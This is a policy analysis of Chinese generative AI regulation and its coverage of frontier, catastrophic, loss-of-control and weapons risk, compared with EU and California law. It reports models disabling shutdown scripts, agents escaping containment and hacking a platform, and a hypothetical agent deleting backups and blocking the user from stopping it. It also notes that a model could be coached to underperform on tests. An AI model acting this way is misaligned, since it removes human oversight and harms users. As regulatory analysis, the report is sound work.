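# Whether China's generative AI rules address frontier and catastrophic AI risk

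## The risks in question and the kinds of Chinese rule that could address them

Seven Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the 2023 Measures) in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The Measures govern services that produce text, images and other content for the Chinese public. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the regulators' main concerns were unlawful or discriminatory content, infringements of personal information rights, and misinformation.

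The 2023 Measures do not specifically address three other dangers: models that are dangerous because of their capabilities, AI systems that people can no longer control, and AI that helps someone make a weapon. Later Chinese documents name these dangers openly, but the ones that describe them most fully have no legal force, and the binding rules added since 2023 cover them only in part.

### The risks

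A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as Mythos, from the American company Anthropic. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that Mythos and models like it could pose serious risks to the country's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Because a model at the frontier one year is ordinary a year or two later, lawmakers who want to regulate frontier models need a measurable stand-in, usually the amount of computing used in training.

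Catastrophic risk means a risk of mass casualties, or of comparable damage to society that is hard to reverse. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A cyberattack that a model carried out without human supervision would qualify if it caused harm on that scale.

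Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Small-scale versions have already occurred. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of individual models that, when told to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task.

Weapons misuse is the use of AI to help make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. An example would be an extremist group without trained biologists getting expert-level help from a chatbot in releasing a pathogen.

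Rules about what a chatbot may say do not establish whether the underlying model poses these risks. A chatbot that declines a question about nerve agents has given a lawful answer, but the same model might still be able to guide a novice to a working weapon once someone had removed its refusals. Finding out requires a dangerous-capability test, which measures what the model can do rather than whether its answers are lawful. The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight.

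### Who makes the rules

China has no single AI law and no dedicated AI regulator. Legal 500 describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write a narrow rule for one technology or use at a time and rely on general cybersecurity and data laws for the rest.

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online content, data and AI services and took the lead on most of the AI-specific rules. It also runs the filing system, which requires certain public AI services to register with the CAC before launch, based on a security assessment. In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide enforcement campaign whose targets included services that had launched without the required registration.

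TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC's guidance and writes most Chinese AI safety standards. It has set up a working group solely for AI safety. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #26* interprets this as a sign that AI safety has become a higher priority and that standards may be written faster. The national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, has also drafted safety guidance. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both promotes the AI industry and helps write technical standards and rules on ethics review.

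Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, place TC260 and CNCERT under the CAC, so the agency that polices online speech also steers most of the work on catastrophic risk. They judge that control over politically sensitive content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules until then, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

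### Which documents bind

Chinese AI rules come in several legal forms. From strongest to weakest:

| Form | Who issues it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The national legislature | Binding, above all the rest | Cybersecurity Law |
| Departmental measures | The CAC, often with other ministries | Binding | The 2023 Measures |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | Standardization Administration of China | Binding in the area it covers | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content |
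| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Standardization Administration of China | Not enforceable by itself | GB/T 45654-2025, on the safety of generative AI services |
| Technical document | TC260 | None by itself | TC260-003, an earlier text on the same subject |
| Framework | TC260, under CAC guidance | None | AI Safety Governance Frameworks 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 |

The top row contains little about AI. A 2025 amendment added Article 20 to the Cybersecurity Law, which directs the state to support AI innovation and strengthen ethical governance, risk prevention and supervision. *AI Safety in China #23* points out that it created no new legal duties for companies. The legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft. One scholarly proposal, which was led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and has no legal standing, would license high-risk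 AI activities and set separate duties for foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many uses).

The three documents at the bottom of the table have the most to offer on catastrophic risk. TC260 led the work on Framework 1.0, released on 9 September 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls that version a governance "toolbox" and not a new hard law. CNCERT organised the drafting of Framework 2.0, released on 15 September 2025. The CAC announced it as a TC260 technical document, so the last two rows differ more in content than in legal status. TC260-003 lists requirements for a service, while the frameworks catalogue risks and suggest countermeasures. TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The notice from the state news agency Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace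 Studies and a data and technology centre of the CAC among the drafters.

None of the three is binding, but they can still matter to a company. In an interview published by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, said Framework 3.0 is guidance, not mandatory law, but that regulators can measure a company against it when they supervise it.

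The effect is stronger with recommended standards. The clearest case is GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), subtitled "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services". No law obliges a company to follow a GB/T standard, but according to its introduction, this one supports filing, registration and testing, chiefly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. A company has to file to launch such a service, and officials can judge the filing against the standard. A company that ignores the standard therefore risks having its filing rejected, and launching without an accepted filing breaks a binding rule.

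The standard is binding only through the filing duty, so it does not bind a developer that has no duty to file, such as one that keeps a model in-house for research or for its own engineers. A recommended standard that no approval procedure uses is only advice, even if its drafters describe the danger well.

### Five questions for each instrument

A document can mention catastrophic risk without requiring anyone to act on it. The answers to five questions show whether a document imposes such a requirement, and they matter more the higher the document is in the table above.

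1. Does a duty begin at some level of capability or computing power? The duties in the 2023 Measures depend on offering a service to the public, which is a fact about the audience and not about the power of the model.
2. Must anyone run a dangerous-capability test? Without one, neither the developer nor the state knows whether the model could help with a weapon or act against its operators.
3. Must the developer put safeguards in place? These might be protection of the model's parameters against theft, limits on what it can do unsupervised, or a tested means of shutting it down.
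4. Must the developer report serious incidents to the state, and does "serious" include a near miss?
5. Can the state stop a model, including one not offered to the public? Danger can arise before any launch. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

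### What the EU and California require

These are not impossible demands. The European Union has written all five into law to some degree, and California the first four.

The EU AI Act has a special class for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also place a model in the class based on its capabilities or impact. Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers of open-source models with systemic risk also have the additional duties.

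*Article 55* sets out those duties. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (attempts to make it misbehave), and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware against intrusion. The article relies on a broad definition of systemic risk that includes harm to public health, safety and public security. The article itself does not list weapons or loss of control.

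The EU goes furthest on the fifth question. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and its guidance presents them as a fallback for when technical talks with the provider are not enough. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A later amendment delayed a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk AI systems, which now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

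The EU law also has a gap, because it covers only models on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach that market. Providers must still consider risks that stem from development, but the power to withdraw a model from the market does little to address the risks of a model that was never released there.

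SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, covers fewer developers and describes the dangers more explicitly. California's attorney general enforces it through civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one, and includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The definition of catastrophic risk, in AGORA's copy of the law, covers expert-level help with CBRN weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control.

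A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer tests for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The developer must also publish a summary of the test results with each new frontier model. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

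The law leaves much of the content to the company. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains that this was deliberate. Because developers hold most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own risk management and gives the state means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The drawback is that California law sets no safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release, as Moses observes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026).

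Incident reporting under SB 53 has already shown a weakness. In July 2026 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools) broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California considered the hack to be below the law's reporting threshold. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require injury, death or actual harm from a catastrophe, so a warning sign that hurts nobody can easily fall outside the reporting requirement. SB 53 also doesn't let the state order a shutdown. In November 2026 the Governor of California put forward recommendations for that power, along with mandatory safety standards, independent testing during both training and deployment, and authority to cap AI systems that design their own successors. These proposals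 are not yet law.

### China's main instruments by date

- 15 August 2023: the 2023 Measures take effect.
- 29 February 2024: TC260 publishes technical document TC260-003, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).
- 9 September 2024: Framework 1.0.
- 1 September 2025: binding measures on labelling AI-generated content take effect, with mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 alongside.
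- 15 September 2025: Framework 2.0.
- 23 September 2025: TC260 issues a guide to emergency response for generative AI services, which LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) summarises.
- Late 2025: the Cybersecurity Law gains its article on AI.
- 1 November 2025: recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025 takes effect.
- Spring 2026: trial measures on AI ethics review take effect.
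- May 2026: the CAC and other bodies issue guidelines on AI agents.
- July 2026: binding measures on human-like companion services take effect.
- 14 September 2026: Framework 3.0.

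## What the 2023 Measures require and what they leave out

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a first draft of the 2023 Measures on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It adopted the revised text at an internal meeting on 23 May and issued it on 10 July, according to the CAC's official Chinese version, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) contains an English translation of all 24 articles.

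Most of the duties fall on "providers", which Article 22 defines as organisations and individuals that use generative AI to offer services, including through an interface that lets other software call the model. The Measures are limited in what they can do about catastrophic risk because the duties apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, and a provider needs a security assessment only if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people.

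### Duties on content, data and users

Article 4 contains the core rules, which bind both providers and users of a service. Its five items apply regardless of a model's capabilities. The first requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that Chinese laws and administrative regulations prohibit. Examples include incitement to subvert the state, content that endangers national security or harms the nation's image, advocacy of terrorism or extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information. The other four cover discrimination, intellectual property and unfair competition, other people's rights and health, and the transparency and accuracy of the service.

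Article 7 comes closest to regulating how developers build models. Providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal ground for using personal information, and take steps to make their training data more accurate and diverse. A developer could comply with all of this and still produce a model with dangerous knowledge of biology, because published scientific papers are usually lawful data.

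Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report to the authorities. A second paragraph covers users. If a provider discovers that someone is using the service for illegal activities, it must warn them, limit their access or cut them off, and it must keep the records and report. (The translation in Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* leaves this paragraph out, but the Chinese original has it.)

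The April draft, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, was more specific on both points. It gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat banned output, and it listed writing malicious software among the misuses for which a provider had to suspend or end service. The final text has neither provision. A provider may still have to act against a user who writes malware, since that can be illegal, but the Measures no longer mention any cyber threat that a capable model could make worse.

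Articles 3 and 16 provide for supervision by type and grade, which means stricter rules for some classes of service than for others. Article 16 requires the responsible ministries to write those rules but does not specify what the grades should depend on. Regulators could therefore create a special tier for highly capable models without new legislation, although it would cover only generative AI services. The Measures do not create such a tier themselves, and Covington (2023) pointed out that they do not define high-risk AI.

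Article 19 lets the authorities carry out inspections. Providers must cooperate and explain the source, scale and type of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work. They must also supply whatever technical and data support the inspectors need. AGORA's English copy has "models" where the Chinese has 规模, which means "scale", so someone reading only the English could conclude that inspectors have an express right to an explanation of the models themselves. The Chinese list is narrower, though it ends with "etc."

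Article 21 bases penalties first on existing statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. Where those contain no applicable rule, officials can issue a warning, circulate a criticism or order corrections. If the provider refuses, or the circumstances are serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The April draft would also have let them terminate a service and impose fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Cai (2023) compared the two versions article by article in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* and judged the final duties more restrained.

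The strongest sanction the Measures add to existing law is taking a service offline. No article lets officials halt a training run, order a developer to delete a model, or restrict who may hold a copy of it.

### Which words appear in the Chinese text

A search of the Chinese text for the vocabulary of frontier and catastrophic risk gives these results:

| Term | Where it appears | What it refers to there |
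|---|---|---|
| Capability (能力) | Articles 17 and 22 | A service's capacity to mobilise society; a model's ability to generate content |
| Autonomy (自主) | Article 6 | China's independent innovation in algorithms, chips and software |
| Computing power (算力) | Article 6 | A resource that developers should share and use efficiently |
| Risk (风险) | Article 5 | Cooperation between companies, universities and others on risk prevention |
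| National security (国家安全) | Articles 1 and 4 | A purpose of the Measures; a ground for banning content |
| Terrorism (恐怖主义) | Article 4 | Something that generated content may not advocate |
| Loss of control (失控) | Nowhere | |
| Weapons (武器), or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials | Nowhere | |

The missing words do not settle the legal question, because a general ban can cover a danger it does not name. They do show that the drafters wrote no rule specifically for these dangers. The Cyberspace Administration of China's later draft rules on human-like AI services, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), repeat the phrase about graded supervision and add that the aim is to prevent abuse and loss of control.

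### Only services offered to the public

The third paragraph of Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption applies no matter how powerful the model is.

The April draft may have gone further, depending on how one reads a single Chinese sentence. Huang and colleagues translate it as applying to the research, development and use of generative AI products, and also to the provision of services to the public. That reading would cover a laboratory with no customers. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) took the same view and described "to the public" as an important addition to the final version.

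Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, consider that translation misleading. They read the draft as applying only to developers that served the public. Clifford Chance's *China Moves to Further Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also described the draft as applying to those who provide services to the public. The Chinese text supports this reading, since the draft already included the phrase about the public, in the same condition as the words on research and development. The CAC probably never proposed to regulate purely internal research, and the July text removed the doubt by expressly exempting it.

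The exemption also had an economic purpose. Reuters' *China publishes interim rules on generative AI* reported that regulators limited the rules to public services to support the technology's development.

Neither the draft nor the final Measures define "the public". Sun and Zeng asked whether the draft covered a service licensed to one company for in-house use, a service open only to certain institutions, or an open-source model that anyone can download. The exemption in the final Measures helps with the first case, because a company that uses a model internally is not serving the public. The other two cases remain open to interpretation.

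### Influence over opinion as the trigger

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing only for those services in scope that have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase comes from rules that the CAC issued in 2018 for internet services in general.

*New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (Creemers, 2018) translates those rules, which cover forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming and similar services, as well as any other service that gives people a channel for expressing opinions or can incite the public to engage in specific activities. An operator must carry out an assessment when it launches such a service, and another if marked user growth or new technology causes a major change in the service's influence on opinion or its power to mobilise people. An increase in a model's capability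 therefore matters under these rules only if it causes such a change.

The 2018 rules include a risk of "losing control", but this refers to the operator losing control of social mobilisation. The concern is that a crowd will organise through the service faster than the operator can respond.

The April draft required security assessments for more services than the final Measures do. Its Article 6 required one before anyone used a generative AI product to serve the public, however little influence the service had. According to Sun and Zeng, seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting the requirement to services with the power to shape opinion or mobilise people, and the final Article 17 does so. The draft would have brought more models before the regulator, including specialised ones with few users, but it would not have introduced a capability test, because it used the assessment from the 2018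 rules.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) still uses this trigger. Its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications, which call models that others have already filed, had completed a simpler registration with local offices.

Covington describes the trigger for review as broad, and a developer that puts a frontier model into a popular chatbot will almost certainly meet it. The state therefore examines many of China's most capable models before launch, though because of their audience rather than their capabilities. The review is mostly about content. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated a draft of the TC260 standard for these services, noted that the draft addresses some cybersecurity concerns but concentrates on output that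 the Communist Party finds objectionable.

A specialised model for designing proteins or viruses could escape examination altogether. If a company offered it only to a few dozen research institutes, it would have little influence on public opinion and might not even count as a public service.

### Whether the national-security wording already covers catastrophic misuse

A lawyer could argue that the Measures cover weapons misuse even though they don't mention it. Article 1 lists national security among their purposes, and Article 4 bans content that endangers it. Instructions for making a nerve agent or an engineered pathogen plainly endanger national security, so a provider whose chatbot supplies them would be breaking a binding rule. The provider would then have to stop the output, retrain the model and report the problem under Article 14. Inspectors could demand technical support under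 Article 19, and officials could suspend the service under Article 21.

The drafting history gives this argument some support. The April draft already banned advocating terrorism, but Cai's comparison shows that the CAC added the words on endangering national security to Articles 1 and 4 only in the final version. Those words are also a better basis for the argument than the terrorism ban, because a neutral, technical answer about a pathogen can endanger national security without advocating terrorism.

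China also had rules on dangerous information online long before generative AI. The Beijing Public Security Bureau's *关于加强互联网危险物品信息管理的通告* (2012) restricts online information about making, selling or buying guns, explosives, highly toxic chemicals and radioactive materials. Only licensed organisations may publish it. The list is open-ended but does not name biological agents. A national rule followed in 2015 and is still valid, according to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Regulations for the Release of Hazardous Substances Information on the Internet* (2015).

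Article 4 refers to content prohibited by "laws and administrative regulations", but the 2015 rule is a departmental rule, which ranks below both. The difference in rank probably matters little in practice, because the 2015 rule is itself binding and the national-security wording is broad.

The argument holds for a public chatbot's answers. A Chinese provider could not credibly claim that the Measures allow its chatbot to explain how to build a weapon.

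The argument is much weaker for dangerous models, because a provider can comply with Article 4 by blocking an output without removing the underlying ability. A ban on outputs gives providers a reason to check what their models will say, but it doesn't require them to find out what the models could do without their safeguards.

The inspection power is the most promising part of the argument. Inspectors could try to demand a dangerous-capability test by citing the word "etc." in Article 19 and the duty to provide "necessary" technical support. The 2018 rules also let provincial authorities call in experts to examine services whose security risks may affect national security. The legal scholar Backer notes that the Measures, like much Chinese legislation of this kind, leave administrators broad discretion. An official worried about a particular public model would probably find a way to examine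 it.

But that depends on an official deciding to ask. The Measures do not tell developers which capabilities to test for, what result would be unacceptable, or how to respond to one. Article 19 also gives inspectors no power over a model that is not part of a public service. And the national-security argument barely covers loss of control, because an AI system that resists shutdown may never produce a sentence that Article 4 prohibits.

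### Four cases

#### A lab trains a frontier model and uses it only internally

If a lab keeps a model for its own engineers, who use it to write code and help design its successor, Article 2 exempts this use. The lab needs no security assessment or filing, and the Measures don't require it to report anything even if its own tests show that the model can help make a weapon or will copy itself to another server.

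Article 7 regulates how providers handle training data, but it does not cover a model that a lab has not released to the public, even if the lab also runs a public chatbot. The lab is a provider of the chatbot, and the unreleased model is not part of that service. Article 7 becomes relevant if the lab later offers the model to the public, and inspectors can then ask about the training data, but by then the lab may have been using the model for months. Other laws apply throughout, for instance if the model breaks into somebody else's network, but the Measures do not help anyone prevent such a break-in.

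#### The lab publishes the model's weights

The Measures do not mention open-source or open-weight models, so whether they cover the release of one depends on whether publishing a model's trained parameters counts as providing a service. Article 22 includes services provided through programmable interfaces "and other means", which a regulator could stretch to cover a download. The more natural reading is that a lab publishing the parameters has released a technology, and that whoever runs the model for the public is the provider.

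On that reading, a company that builds a public chatbot in China on the downloaded model has all of a provider's duties, while people who run the model privately or serve only users abroad have none. A Chinese court has divided responsibility similarly. According to Just Security, the court in an infringement case treated commercial use and modification of an open-source model as important to how much care a company owed.

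The broader reading would not achieve much either. Article 14 requires a provider to stop illegal output and cut off users who break the law, but the lab can do neither once the model is running on other people's computers. Only an assessment before publication would help, and Article 17 limits that requirement to services that can influence opinion or mobilise people. If the lab runs its own chatbot on the same model, the lab has probably gone through this assessment, but it covers the chatbot with its filters in place, not what strangers could do with the weights.

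The government also has a reason to be careful about restricting open-weight releases. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that these releases let developers around the world improve Chinese models, which offsets some of the effect of American export controls on advanced chips.

#### A public chatbot answers a question about making a weapon

The Measures work best in this case. They cover the service, Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, and the answer very probably breaches Article 4. When the provider discovers the answer, Article 14 requires it to stop the output, correct the model and report the matter. If the user was doing something illegal, the provider must also restrict the user's account and keep the records. Officials can suspend the service if the provider refuses to fix the problem or the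 circumstances are serious.

Article 14 requires a provider to act once it discovers an illegal answer, but sets no deadline for reporting it to the authorities. The same reporting rule covers an answer that could lead to mass casualties and an obscene picture. A user who splits a weapons project into many innocent-looking questions may never receive a clearly illegal answer. If the chatbot refuses a question, the provider has nothing to report, even if slightly different wording would have worked.

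#### A public agent acts outside its instructions

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete some old files. The agent deletes the backups as well, then changes its own permissions so that the user cannot stop it.

The Measures probably apply to the service, because the agent runs on a model that generates text, but it is harder to find a duty that the provider has breached. The agent's commands are not subversive, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, so the first paragraph of Article 14 does not apply. The second paragraph concerns users who break the law, and this user did nothing wrong. If the agent had leaked personal information, the provider could be liable under the privacy provisions in Articles 4, 9 and 11, but those provisions protect the data and do not address whether a person can stop the agent.

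Article 13 is the closest fit. It requires providers to offer "safe, stable, and sustained services" so that users can use them normally. An agent that destroys a user's files is not safe, so a regulator could use the article to order corrections afterward. But the article reads mainly as a rule about keeping the service running, and it does not require the provider to limit what the agent can do, maintain a working off switch or report the incident. The CAC and other bodies later addressed agents in separate guidelines.

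### Why content came first

Regulators explained the Measures in terms of information and data. The official Q&A that accompanied them, which the Fushun Public Security Bureau reproduces in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, lists four problems that generative AI had caused: false information, violations of personal information rights, data security threats, and bias and discrimination. A CAC official gave a similar list in Xinhua's *China moves to support generative AI, regulate applications* (2023).

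The same questions and answers quote Xi Jinping telling the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, to take seriously both the development of 通用人工智能 and the prevention of risk. The Chinese term can mean general-purpose AI or artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most kinds of thinking. So the leadership had connected more general AI with risk in 2023, but the CAC did not create a specific duty to address that concern.

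Sun and Zeng concluded from the draft that the main risk the CAC foresaw was the use of generative AI to manipulate public opinion and fuel social mobilisation. They also thought the draft was influenced by events in the news, such as data leaks, fraud, and foreign reports of defamation by chatbots and of suicides after conversations with them. These harms had already happened, while weapons misuse and loss of control were still mostly predictions when the CAC wrote the draft, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Zou and Zhang, in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, likewise describe the Measures as an attempt to reduce the risks of public-facing generative AI.

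The CAC also already had tools for regulating content. Creemers traces the agency's rise to a crackdown on social media in 2013 and writes that the danger of destabilised public opinion is a key part of how the Chinese government defines cybersecurity. By 2023 the agency had the 2018 security assessment, a registry of recommendation algorithms and rules on synthetic media. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* finds that Article 17 requires essentially the same thing as the earlier registration rules. The CAC applied existing procedures to chatbots and went from draft to publication in about three months. Testing for dangerous capabilities would have required expertise and methods that a content regulator did not have at hand.

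Enforcement has stayed close to these origins. In July 2026 the CAC announced that it had taken action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information in the first phase of its campaign against AI misuse, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

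## What a service is tested for before release

The 2023 Measures require a security assessment for public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people, but they do not specify what the assessment should measure. TC260 specified this in a February 2024 technical document, TC260-003, and then in a national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025.

TC260-003 and the 2025 standard both test whether a model's answers are acceptable, but neither tests for dangerous capabilities. TC260-003 does have one sentence telling companies to watch for deception, self-replication and weapons, but the 2025 standard dropped it.

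### How a company files

A company files through the provincial office of the CAC, before launch. A Guangzhou city government guide to the Cyberspace Administration of China's procedure describes six steps:

1. The company contacts the provincial office and obtains the filing form.
2. It prepares its documents according to the form and the assessment criteria.
3. It assesses its own service, writes up the results and sets up test accounts for the officials.
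4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own safety tests. If the service fails, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model in line with the office's comments, then submits again. If it passes, the office forwards the case to the national CAC.
6. The national CAC reviews the documents again and carries out a technical review. A service that passes receives a filing number, and one that fails has to start the filing over.

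The main documents are the form, the safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for annotating training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The company must also describe its training data and explain how its algorithm works.

Officials receive two kinds of test account, one with the company's additional moderation layer and one without it. They can use the second to see how the model answers when its output isn't filtered, though the model still has any refusals the company trained into it.

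A company whose service calls a model that another company has already filed needs only a simpler registration. The Guangzhou guide exempts these companies from submitting a safety assessment report, with no exception for those that give the model new tools. An agent built on a filed chatbot could therefore launch without a report on what the tools allow it to do.

Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that CAC officials would question models about political topics and Xi Jinping. One company failed the first round for reasons it did not understand and passed later after some guesswork. According to Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*, the CAC also sent auditors to companies including ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI, where they examined training data and safety processes. Both reports were about censorship and might have left out any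 questions about weapons. The two TC260 documents are better evidence of what a company has to prepare for.

### The 31 risks

Each document has an appendix of 31 risks, and the two lists are almost identical. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of them.

| Group | Risks | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values (8) | Subversion; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism and instability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and obscenity; false and harmful information; other prohibited content | At least 50 |
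| Discrimination (9) | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination | At least 50 |
| Commercial violations (5) | Intellectual property; business ethics; trade secrets; monopoly and unfair competition; other violations | At least 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights (7) | Physical or mental health; likeness; reputation; honour; privacy; personal information; other rights | At least 20 |
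| Failures in sensitive services such as medical advice (2) | Grossly inaccurate content; content too unreliable to help the user | At least 20 |

None of the 31 entries mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A company can include questions about making a nerve agent, which would fit under national security, terrorism, other prohibited content or harm to health, but it doesn't have to. It could fill the national security category with 50 questions about state secrets and meet the requirement.

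Loss of control does not fit anywhere in the list, because every entry describes something wrong with a piece of content.

TC260-003 made the list of 31 risks a formal part of its requirements, while the Standardization Administration of China's 2025 standard labels the list as reference material. The change probably matters little, since the main text of the 2025 standard still uses the same risks to define an acceptable answer.

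### Rules for training data

Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the company must check a random sample of it. The company may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy" information, which mainly means content with one of the 29 risks in the first four groups. It repeats the check after collection and then filters all the remaining data.

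An assessor draws at least 4,000 items by hand for each type of data (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software then checks at least a tenth of the data, of which at least 98 percent must be clean. Other rules require consent for personal information, respect for intellectual property, several sources for each language, and a reasonable mix of domestic and foreign material.

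These rules would probably exclude a forum devoted to bomb-making but not a virology journal.

The standard also requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. This is one of the few requirements that concern the model itself rather than its output. The inspections could reveal tampering with the training data, but they don't test for dangerous skills learned in ordinary training.

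### Question banks and pass marks

The company builds three banks of questions. One checks whether the model's answers are acceptable. Another contains questions the model should refuse, and the third contains questions it should answer, including some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The third bank discourages companies from building a model that passes by refusing every sensitive question. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a press report that the CAC also limits how many questions a model may decline in the CAC's own tests.

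The 2025 standard gives these numbers:

| Test | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in the smallest sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable | 100 in each check |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

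TC260-003 has the same figures, except that it requires two separate software checks, one using keywords and one using a classification model. In both documents, the 90 percent rate applies to the model's direct output, before any outside filter changes it.

These numbers differ in weight. The 2025 standard puts the 90 percent rate in its main text, but the refusal rates and bank sizes only in an appendix of reference methods. TC260-003 had required the refusal rates and recommended the bank sizes.

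Companies seem to prepare far more test questions than the minimum. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal article reporting that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. Roughly half of the second set concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A larger set can include more questions about weapons, but companies still choose the questions.

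Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, also drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes a small industry of firms that train chatbots to pass the test, much as tutors prepare students for exams. This is not necessarily a problem for content rules, because the regulator wants chatbots to learn to give lawful answers. But the same coaching would undermine a test for dangerous capabilities, because a model could learn to do badly on the test questions while keeping the capability.

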